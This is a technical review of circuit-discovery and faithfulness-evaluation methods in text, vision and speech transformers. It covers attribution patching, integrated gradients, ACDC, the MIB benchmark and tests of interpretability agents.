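An inaccurate estimate can still be good enough to find a circuit, since the analyst only needs to separate edges with large effects from edges with small ones. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than EAP alone on the Python task.

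EAP can't use KL divergence, although ACDC worked best with it on two of these tasks. EAP takes its gradients from the unpatched model on the normal input, where the divergence compares the model's predictions with themselves. The divergence is therefore at its minimum, and every gradient is zero.

### Averaging the gradient between two inputs

A gradient can also be zero for a component that has a large effect. Suppose the output is min(*a*, 1), where *a* is a neuron's activation. On the normal input *a* is 2, and on the counterfactual it is 0. Patching the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0, a true effect of size 1. But when *a* is 2, a small change in it doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching estimates the effect as 0 × 2 = 0.

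The remedy is to compute the gradient at several points between the two inputs and average the results. With five steps, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 between the inputs gives 0.8, which is much closer to the true effect. With enough steps, the estimate would approach 1.

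Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied this technique, known as integrated gradients, to edges. The analyst blends the input embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. With one blend, or step, the method is identical to EAP. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on the number task, but three or more gave similarly high faithfulness on all three tasks they tested. They chose five steps to leave a margin for error, which makes the method about five times slower than EAP.

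Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 steps for an accurate result. Hanna and colleagues needed only five, partly because their scores did not have to be accurate. The scores did not closely match the real patching effects, but the resulting circuits were still faithful.

More steps might not fix the mismatch, because patching changes one component and leaves the others as they were, whereas a blended input changes all of them at once. The table shows how much this can matter, adding two invented cases to the one above. In both added cases, *a* and *b* are 1 on the normal input and 0 on the counterfactual.

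| Output | True effect of patching *a* alone | Plain gradient | Five-step average |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(*a*, 1), with *a* going from 2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| *a* × *b* | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| min(*a* + *b*, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

When the output needs both components, the plain gradient is right and the average is too low, because *b* has also shrunk in the blends. When either component is enough on its own, patching *a* alone does nothing, but the average is still 0.4. That is wrong as an estimate of patching, but it may be more useful to an analyst who wants to find backup heads.

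### Blending two images

Nikankin and colleagues used the five-step version to find circuits in VLMs. They scored heads and neurons at each position instead of edges. Each prompt had a randomly chosen counterfactual prompt with a different answer. With $e$ and $e'$ for the input embeddings of the two prompts, the score is

$$E(u)=\left|\,(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_u}\right|_{\,e'+\frac{i}{5}(e-e')}\right|.$$

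They averaged each component's score over prompts and kept the components with the highest averages. The formula is the same for text and image prompts, so it blends image tokens just as it blends word embeddings. At the third step, each image token is 60% the token from the original picture and 40% the token at the same position in the other picture.

It isn't clear what such a vector represents. Text has a version of this problem, since a point halfway between "Rome" and "Paris" isn't a word. But two text prompts written to one template usually differ in a few tokens, while two unrelated pictures can differ at every image token. The blended vector also generally isn't what the encoder would output for a blend of the two pictures, because the encoder isn't linear.

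The gradients might therefore describe how the model handles inputs it would never normally receive, which is similar to Zhang and Nanda's worry about noise. But image tokens already vary continuously, so a point between two of them may be closer to the model's normal inputs than a point between two words.

An analyst could test this by individually patching a few hundred components from across the range of scores and checking whether the effects fall in roughly the same order. Using ten steps instead of five wouldn't answer the question, because the additional points are blends too. Closely matched images, such as a dog and a cat on the same sofa, should reduce the problem, since many of their tokens would hardly differ. Nikankin and colleagues tested the finished circuits without blending, which provides a separate check on whether the ranking was useful.

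### Edge circuits in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, compared gradient estimates with real patching on images. They studied two vision transformers, neither of which generates text. One, ViT-B, classifies ImageNet photographs, and the other is the image encoder of OpenCLIP, which matches photographs with descriptions. Their method, Vi-CD, is ACDC with three main changes:

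- The counterfactual is the same photograph with the object cut out and the gap filled with plausible background.
- All heads in a layer share one input node. This cuts the number of edges into attention by a factor of 12 and leaves about 2,000 edges in total. The resulting circuit shows which components feed a layer's attention, but not which head uses them.
- The rule for removing an edge uses the logit of the correct class instead of KL divergence.

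For each class, such as "zebra", they used 128 photographs that the model had classified correctly. On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges kept nearly all of the model's accuracy. Integrated gradients needed about ten times as many edges to reach comparable accuracy, and plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Using five or ten steps instead of three made little difference, so too few steps can't be the main reason for the gap.

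A photograph and its filled-in version match closely, so this should be a favourable case for blending. The result therefore suggests that gradient-based circuits in VLMs may be larger than necessary. But the tenfold figure may not carry over, because Nikankin and colleagues scored heads and neurons in a decoder, not edges in an image model.

The accuracy figures also come only from photographs of the target class, so they don't show whether a "zebra" circuit would reject a photograph of a horse. Żukowska and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the circuits are specific to their classes. When they merged the circuits for two classes, the merged circuit could tell those classes apart without further training.

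They repeated the search 20 times per class with different samples of photographs, and the circuits were similar but not identical. Any two circuits typically shared 60 to 80% of the edges that appeared in at least one of them. For circuits of equal size, this means that about 75 to 89% of each circuit's edges were also in the other. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy in the model, with several overlapping circuits able to perform the same task. Some of the variation probably comes from the method, because agreement improved steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 photographs, and an early choice between two similar edges can affect every later removal.

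They also used the circuits to defend OpenCLIP against typographic attacks, in which a word written on a photograph makes the model name that word instead of the object. For the circuit search, they used the photograph with the word as the normal input and the photograph without it as the counterfactual. They then estimated how the word shifts activations along the circuit and removed that shift. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text ran around the border, that accuracy fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

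The fall in attack success is not very informative by itself, because they set the intervention strength to achieve a 90% reduction. The small loss of accuracy is more informative, as is the comparison with the same number of edges outside the circuit. Intervening on those edges did not reduce attack success until the model's general performance had deteriorated badly.

Vi-CD patches every edge at least once, and Żukowska and colleagues name the computation this requires as a practical limitation. They leave the largest transformers to future work.

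### Ranking heads without a counterfactual input

All these methods depend on the choice of a counterfactual input. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, rank components by using paraphrases instead. They reason that the gradients for several wordings of a prompt should agree on what the task requires and differ on what is particular to each wording. Their method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), uses gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its activations. It has four steps:

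1. For each example, compute the gradient of the loss on several paraphrases and average the results.
2. Divide these averaged gradients into blocks, with one block for attention and one for the MLP in each layer.
3. In each block, use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the examples' gradients are strongest. Keep enough directions to account for 95% of the gradients' total squared length.
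4. Score each head or MLP matrix by multiplying two numbers. One measures how well the gradients in its block agree across examples, and the other how much of the retained directions lies in its own weights, adjusted for the number of weights.

If $g_i$ is the part of example $i$'s averaged gradient that belongs to a block, the agreement among $N$ examples is

$$c=\left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|}\right\|.$$

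It is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and close to 0 if they cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCA on twelve text tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M and report that it matched or outperformed EAP and its variants. On the indirect-object task, the ten highest-ranked heads in GPT-2 small all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. Ten heads chosen at random would include about two from that circuit. Zhang and colleagues still needed counterfactual inputs to evaluate the rankings, because they did so by replacing the top-ranked components' activations with corrupted ones.

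SCA computes gradients only on normal inputs, so a component like the one in the min(*a*, 1) example could again score close to zero. It scores attention heads using their value and output matrices but not their query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends. The gradient of a weight also sums contributions from every token position, so an analyst of a VLM could learn that a head matters but not whether it matters at the image tokens or at the question tokens.

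It is easy to paraphrase the question given to a VLM, but less clear how to paraphrase the image. Photographs of the same dog from several angles might work, or photographs of different dogs, and the two sets would probably produce different component rankings.

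## Checking whether a circuit explains the behaviour

A scoring method gives the analyst a ranked list of components or a set of edges that passed a threshold. The analyst still has to check that the selected parts can do the task on their own (faithfulness), that nothing important is missing (completeness), and that no part is superfluous (minimality). Wang and colleagues, who defined these three criteria, found that their 26-head circuit did fairly well on faithfulness, passed a lenient test of minimality, and failed the hardest test of completeness.

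### The three criteria

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference. $F(M)$ is the model's normal score. $F(C)$ is the circuit's score, measured by running the model with everything outside $C$ ablated. $F(M\setminus K)$ is the model's score with a set of components $K$ ablated.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(M\setminus K)-F(C\setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of components in $C$.
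- Minimality: for every component $v$ in $C$, there is some set $K$ of other components in $C$ for which $|F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))|$ is large.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the criteria with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and combines their outputs with an OR, so either one is enough for the right answer. Suppose $F$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the proposed circuit is $C_1$ alone. Then $F(C_1)=1$, the same as for the full model, so $C_1$ is perfectly faithful. But ablating $K=C_1$ leaves nothing in the proposed circuit, while the full model still produces the right answer through $C_2$. The gap is 1, so $C_1$ is incomplete.

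The two circuits together are both faithful and complete. But removing a single component $v$ of $C_1$ from the pair does not change the score, because $C_2$ still performs the task. The definition of minimality therefore lets the analyst remove a set $K$ of other components first. With $K=C_2$, removing $v$ lowers the score from 1 to 0, which shows that the model uses $v$. Removing a component unrelated to the task would not change the score, whatever else the analyst removed. Without the minimality criterion, the best circuit would always be the full model, which is perfectly faithful and complete.

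### How the indirect-object circuit did

To run their circuit, Wang and colleagues left all MLPs intact and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. The circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

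Wang and colleagues couldn't test completeness exhaustively, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When they removed random sets of heads, or a whole class such as the name movers, the scores of the model and the circuit stayed close. They then searched for bad cases by building up $K$ one head at a time, each time choosing from ten randomly drawn candidates. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's normal score. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. They could not say what such mixed sets had in common, so they could not identify what the incomplete circuit was missing.

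The search may have missed larger gaps between model and circuit. The main text describes it as maximizing this gap, but the appendix pseudocode picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's own score the most.

For minimality, they chose a suitable set $K$ for each head. These are some of the results:

| Head | Class | Removed beforehand | Score before removing the head | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
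| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | 11.10 | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Every head changed the score by at least 1% of 3.56, though head 9.0 only just did. The criterion also ignores the direction of the change. Head 9.6 normally helps the model write "Mary", but it passes because removing it after the other two name movers raised the score. The test is weak because a head passes if it has some effect under at least one condition.

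The table also conflicts with the faithfulness result. Its entry for head 9.9 starts from the intact circuit, which should score 3.10, but the table lists that score as 2.62, or 74% of the full model's score. Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### A circuit half the size that looks more faithful

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit of 13 heads: the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Its score was only 0.1 below the full model's, a recovery of about 97%. On faithfulness alone, it would rank above the 26-head circuit.

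The minimality results suggest why. The naive circuit leaves out the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference, and the backup name movers, which mostly raise it. In the full circuit, removing the two negative heads raised the score by 1.45, from 2.62 to 4.07. With the name movers already removed, removing six of the backup heads one after another lowered it by 1.30, from 2.11 to 0.81. The two changes can't be added directly, because different heads were missing in each case, but they are similar in size and opposite in sign. Leaving out both groups could therefore change the score very little.

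The completeness tests partly separated the two circuits. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads left the full model scoring much higher than the naive circuit but close to the 26-head one. When a greedy search chose which heads to remove, both circuits had similarly large gaps from the full model.

### The normalised score for text and images

Dividing the circuit's score by the model's, as in the 87% figure, treats a logit difference of zero as the starting point. That makes less sense when the ablated components take their values from a counterfactual input with a different right answer. A model with everything ablated then prefers the other answer, so its logit difference is negative. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore subtract the score of the fully ablated model, written $F(\varnothing)$:

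$$f(C)=\frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}.$$

A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means it matches the full model. Nikankin and colleagues use this normalisation for both text and image prompts in their study of VLMs.

In the invented example of the dog and the cat on the same sofa, the full model's logit difference is +6 on the dog image, and −5 when every head and neuron takes its value from the cat image. If a proposed circuit gives +4, its faithfulness is (4 + 5) / (6 + 5) = 9/11, or 0.82. The simple ratio would be 4/6, or 0.67. A circuit with no preference between the two words scores 5/11, or 0.45, on the normalised scale, because its logit difference of 0 is 5 points above the cat baseline. Readers used to the older ratio may find these scores misleadingly high.

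Nikankin and colleagues built circuits from increasing shares of the top-ranked components (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and so on) and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, these circuits contained 7% of the components for text tasks and 15% for image tasks. The 80% cut-off is a convention taken from earlier studies and has no special theoretical meaning. In the sofa example, any circuit with a logit difference above 3.8 would pass. A cut-off of 90% would probably have given larger circuits, so the 7% and 15% can only be interpreted together with the cut-off.

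The faithfulness score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in Gemma. Adding components moved the score towards 1, but not steadily. A circuit that scores 3.48 would pass an 80% cut-off although it behaves very differently from the model. Because the score does not change steadily, adding components to the smallest circuit that passes may also produce one that fails.

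### The score depends on how the rest is ablated

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares the tests used in seven earlier circuit studies and finds that no two studies used the same procedure. It then repeats the test of the indirect-object circuit with small variations.

| Variation | Effect on the 87% score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
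| Use activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower (not statistically significant for edges) |
| Make no distinction between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the subject first | Higher than for sentences that name the indirect object first |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

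Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The result for edges is awkward because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as heads joined by specific connections. Their own test kept all connections between the heads, so it checked the choice of heads but not the choice of connections.

The percentage a circuit recovers can depend on whether we average the scores before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing sentence by sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Nikankin and colleagues also compute the ratio for each prompt first, but they subtract the fully ablated score, which usually makes the denominator larger and should make extreme ratios rarer.

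Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The middle half of the scores could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

Miller and colleagues think some choices in measuring faithfulness have a right answer. An analyst who claims that a circuit consists of specific edges should ablate edges, and one who claims that it involves specific token positions should test those positions. Other choices help to define the task. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions. Setting that connection to zero breaks the model, but replacing its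 value with one from another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task.

Conmy and colleagues counted that connection as part of the correct circuit but searched for the circuit by swapping activations, so their algorithms seemed to miss it. When Miller and colleagues made the definition of the correct circuit consistent with the search method and scored all the algorithms on edges, ACDC and the two competing algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest using zero ablation to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to find the one that determines which name.

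This reply works for the type of ablation but not for every choice in the table. Using more reference sentences, or averaging percentages in a different order, doesn't define a different task. For these choices, researchers can at best report the exact procedure and show that the conclusion holds under reasonable alternatives.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

In the OR example, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are equally faithful, so an analyst could report either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits reproduced its output without error. A single circuit also allowed several interpretations, which assigned different logic gates to its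 neurons but all fitted the activations.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports alternative circuits in pre-trained language models from three families, so they do not seem limited to such tiny networks. The study took groups of neurons like those researchers report as responsible for an answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Zero ablation and resampling (replacing activations with those from another input) gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

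Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to continue a repeated sequence, as in "A B C D … A B C", but the tokens came from different frequency bands, from rare to common. For each model, the researchers ran three searches on each band and three on a control set that sampled tokens by frequency.

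ACDC found different circuits for different bands of token frequency, and larger ones for rare tokens. These differences do not show that the models copy rare and common tokens differently, because edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that each ACDC search returns one of many interchangeable sets of edges.

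To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. On these models, the same procedure found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

The interchangeable edges were visible only when the test kept exactly the edges that ACDC had selected. Keeping all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, a common alternative, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues claim to identify only sets of heads and neurons, so keeping all connections is reasonable for them, but their faithfulness scores then give no evidence about which of those connections the VLM uses.

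*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits identified under different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, who changed the input tokens and kept the task fixed. If the ablation helps to define the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, changing the analysis could select a different computation.

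How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants to predict or control a model's behaviour may accept any circuit that lets them do so, whereas someone who wants to understand the model may need stricter criteria. Completeness is one such criterion, and in the OR example only the union of $C_1$ and $C_2$ meets it. Full completeness tests take too much computation for large models, so Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search as a precaution and keeping the edges that most runs select.

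### Comparing discovery methods on the same tasks

Since researchers test circuits in so many ways, scores from different papers rarely show which discovery method works best. Mueller and colleagues fixed the tasks, the counterfactual inputs and the test procedure. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers four kinds of text task:

- indirect-object identification;
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits;
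- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box;
- multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an easy and a hard set.

The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Another small model was trained to contain a known indirect-object circuit, so the circuit a method finds can be compared with the known one.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers use faithfulness for two different purposes. Some want the components that help with the task, while others want everything that affects it, including components that lower the score. They therefore use two measures. If $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, then

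$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits do the task well, while a CMD (circuit-model distance) close to 0 means they behave like the full model. Leaving out negative name movers can push $f$ above 1, which improves CPR and worsens CMD. Both measures average over circuit sizes, so neither needs an 80% cut-off. Mueller and colleagues estimate these averages from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges.

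The table gives some of the CMD results. Dashes mark tests that were too expensive to run.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Answer in prompt, Llama-3.1 | Hard science, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
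| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Whole components, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

EAP with integrated gradients over the inputs, the method Hanna and colleagues proposed, did best on average on both measures, but plain EAP did slightly better on the two Llama-3.1 tasks shown here.

Patching every edge, which the gradient methods only approximate, did badly on Qwen-2.5. On the model with the known circuit, it scored 0.28, where chance is 0.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor results came from running it on too few examples, because it is so slow. They also note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together. The gradient methods also score edges one at a time, so this second explanation can't account for the whole difference.

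On the MIB benchmark, methods that select whole components did much worse than those that select edges. Nikankin and colleagues used a component-based method on VLMs, but MIB's result doesn't apply directly to their work. MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing edges, which makes component circuits large by definition, and Nikankin and colleagues also separated components by token position. None of MIB's tasks includes images, so the benchmark can't show which method is best for a VLM.

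### From a faithful circuit to an explanation

A faithful circuit shows which parts of a model are enough for a task, but not what those parts compute. The second half of MIB tests explanations more directly. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, then claims that a particular direction or set of directions in the model's activations holds one of the algorithm's variables.

For addition, the algorithm might carry a 1 when the last digits add up to ten or more. It would carry a 1 for 17 + 25, which gives 42, but not for 30 + 47. If the researcher has found the activations that store the carry, copying them from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32. This is activation patching with a specific wrong answer predicted in advance. The prediction can fail even if the activations matter a great deal, because damaging them would usually produce some other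 number.

Distributed alignment search, which uses the proposed algorithm to guide which directions it learns to patch, was the most successful method on average. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. When the variable was the carry in addition, distributed alignment search produced the predicted sum only 65% of the time, even at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B. Either the method had not fully isolated the carry, or the model doesn't add in quite this way. When the variable was the position of the right answer in an easy science question, the best layer reached 84%.

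Wang and colleagues applied similar logic when they altered the name and position signals in their sentences. Each combination had a predictable effect on the logit difference, which supports their account of the S-inhibition heads in a way that the 87% score does not.

### Agents that already know the published circuit

Some researchers now use language models to design the experiments and describe what each component of a circuit does. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tests such an agent by comparing its descriptions with those in six published circuit analyses. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, receives the components of a circuit and can run patching experiments, inspect attention and write new prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judges whether each description matches the published one.

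The agent came reasonably close to the human analyses, though a simpler system that saw one fixed set of results did about as well. Haklay and colleagues then prompted Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed the classes of heads with their layer and head numbers. It correctly named the three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads but wrongly included heads 1.4 and 2.2 among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5 also showed signs of recalling the task.

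A match with the paper therefore doesn't show that the agent worked anything out. Claude did not state during the analysis that it recognized the task, and most of the explanations did not use the paper's terms, so an evaluator could easily have missed the problem. The simpler system, which also used Claude, gave at least one clue when it described head 9.9 with the paper's term "name mover". On other tasks, Claude could sometimes guess a plausible mechanism without having memorized it.

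Recall doesn't fully explain Claude's accuracy, which also depended on the experimental evidence. When Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions, its accuracy changed little at lower noise levels but fell sharply when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled. The stable accuracy at lower levels could mean that Claude relied on memory, or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

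Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. In 150 ordinary texts, Haklay and colleagues found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the label would lose a point for disagreeing with it, even though the agent might be right. Zhang and colleagues also used a published circuit as an answer key when they ranked heads by gradients. Their method can't reproduce an answer memorised from a paper, but its score still depends on the key being correct.

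Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require known correct answers. They swap the QK matrices of two heads, and separately their OV matrices, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If the heads do the same job, the change should be small, and a good grouping should put such heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published grouping of the indirect-object heads in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's groupings averaged 0.03. The test doesn't check how an agent describes the heads, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe their job wrongly.

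## Working out what a head does in image and speech models

A name such as "previous-token head" is a claim about what a head does, and showing that a circuit is faithful doesn't prove the claim. In text models, researchers usually check such a claim by reading the head's attention pattern, projecting its output onto the vocabulary, testing the head on synthetic input, and ablating it alongside a control set. Each step relies on properties of text tokens that image patches and audio units may lack.

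### The four steps on patches and audio units

An analyst can plot attention as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) does this for "Mr. Dursley, Mrs. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", where the tokenizer splits each surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". A previous-token head produces a line just below the main diagonal. An induction head produces short diagonal stripes, because a later "D" attends to the first "urs" and a later "urs" to the first "ley".

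Models usually process image tokens row by row, so attention to the previous token means something different in an image than in text. In Gemma 3's 16 by 16 grid, the token before a patch is its left-hand neighbour or, at the start of a row, the patch at the far right of the row above. The patch directly above is 16 positions back. In speech, one word spans many audio tokens, so the previous token is usually part of the same word. An analyst can instead add up attention over a whole region, but the total then depends on how many tokens the region contains.

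The second step is to find out what the head writes. The copy score for name movers tested whether a head raises the logit of the name it attends to. A patch of blue fur has no vocabulary entry, so it has no logit. An analyst can still check whether the head raises the logit of "blue", but not whether it copied anything from that patch. Speech is easier if the model uses a fixed list of audio units, because each unit then has a logit.

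A fixed list also allows the usual induction test on repeated random tokens. For images, the analyst would have to repeat random patches, and the encoder may turn two identical patches into different tokens because their surroundings differ. Feeding repeated random vectors straight into the decoder avoids this, but the analyst then has to decide whether vectors must be identical to count as a match or only similar. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) lists this among the design choices for such tests. In Gemma 3, image tokens also attend in both directions, so the first copy could attend to the second.

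The last step needs controls because removing any large set of heads does some damage. Saanum and colleagues ablated an equal number of random non-induction heads, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) draws its random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores. Ideally the controls also come from the same layers, but that isn't always possible. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. This group includes more than half the heads in each of 17 layers, so the layer-matched control had to share 222 heads with it. Ablating that control removed 90.5% of the model's gain from seeing a sequence repeated. Small effects can mislead too. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in GPT-2 large removed only 3.6% of that gain, apparently because other heads compensated.

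An analyst who claims that a head in a multimodal model processes images should also check that the model can still do text tasks without that head.

### Heads that attend to images

An early study of image heads relied mainly on attention and ablation. Bi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models*, examined nine versions of LLaVA with 3.8 to 13 billion parameters. The models answered counting questions about photographs with a single digit, and the researchers measured how much attention each head paid to the image when producing it. If $\alpha$ is the head's total attention to the image and $l$ its layer, the score is

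$$\text{Score}=\alpha\,\bigl(1+C\,f(l)\bigr),\qquad f(l)=\frac{k}{l+\epsilon}+a\,e^{-bl}.$$

The concentration $C$ is high when the head attends to only a few tokens. The function $f$ gives early layers a bonus to make up for their more diffuse attention.

High attention to the image isn't very informative in these models. A typical prompt had about 650 tokens, 576 of them from the image, so a head that attends evenly to everything gives the image 89% of its attention. Still, Bi and colleagues found that scores correlated above 0.8 between related models and below 0.1 between models from different families. Drawing a box around the relevant object hardly changed which heads attended to the image, but additional heads did so when the question named the object.

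In LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking the 20 highest-scoring heads in the first third of the layers cut accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, by 28 points. Masking 20 random heads from the same layers cut it by 4 points, and masking the 20 highest-scoring heads in the last third cut it by 7. These figures are approximate, because another table in the paper lists almost the same unmasked scores under LLaVA-1.6.

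Masking the top 50 early heads cut POPE accuracy from about 85% to between 10% and 16%. Guessing yes or no would score about 50%, so the models must have stopped producing usable answers. Masking 100 other early heads did similar damage. All three benchmarks in these ablations use images, so these results can't establish whether the heads are specific to vision. "Visual head" here means a head that attends strongly to the image. NOTICE's names for BLIP's heads similarly describe where the heads attend.

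### Testing induction heads on speech

*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct test of induction heads outside text. The test used SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on mixed text and speech. An encoder turns audio into units from a fixed list, each covering 25 milliseconds, and the language model predicts both text tokens and speech units.

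Pouw and colleagues gave the model example sentences in both text and speech, then a new sentence in text only, which it had to read aloud. They transcribed its speech with a separate speech recognizer and counted the errors. One example reduced the errors and a second reduced them further, although the examples shared no words with the new sentence.

They computed prefix-matching scores in two ways. The first was the test on random tokens, following the recipe of Crosbie and Shutova, with separate runs for text tokens, speech units and a mixture. The second used the reading prompts themselves. Let $T_m$ be the tokens of modality $m$ (text or speech), $R_m$ those that had already occurred in the prompt, and $p(i)$ the earlier position of token $i$. With $A$ for attention weights, a head's score is

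$$S_m=\frac{1}{|T_m|}\sum_{i\in R_m}A_{i,\,p(i)+1}.$$

As a baseline, they measured attention to a random earlier token instead. The two methods gave similar distributions of scores across heads. They used the prompt-based scores to form these sets, and ablated each by setting its heads' outputs to zero:

| Heads ablated | Number | Effect on the reading task |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on speech | 50 | Large drop |
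| Highest scores on text | 50 | Large drop |
| In the speech set only | 25 | Similarly large drop |
| In the text set only | 25 | Smaller drop |
| Most attention to random earlier tokens | 50 | Slight improvement |
| Random heads from the rest | 50 | Small drop |

The speech and text sets share 25 heads. Two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share two or three on average, so many heads seem to match prefixes in both modalities. Ablating the 25 speech-only heads was the most informative test, because it did much more damage than ablating 50 random heads.

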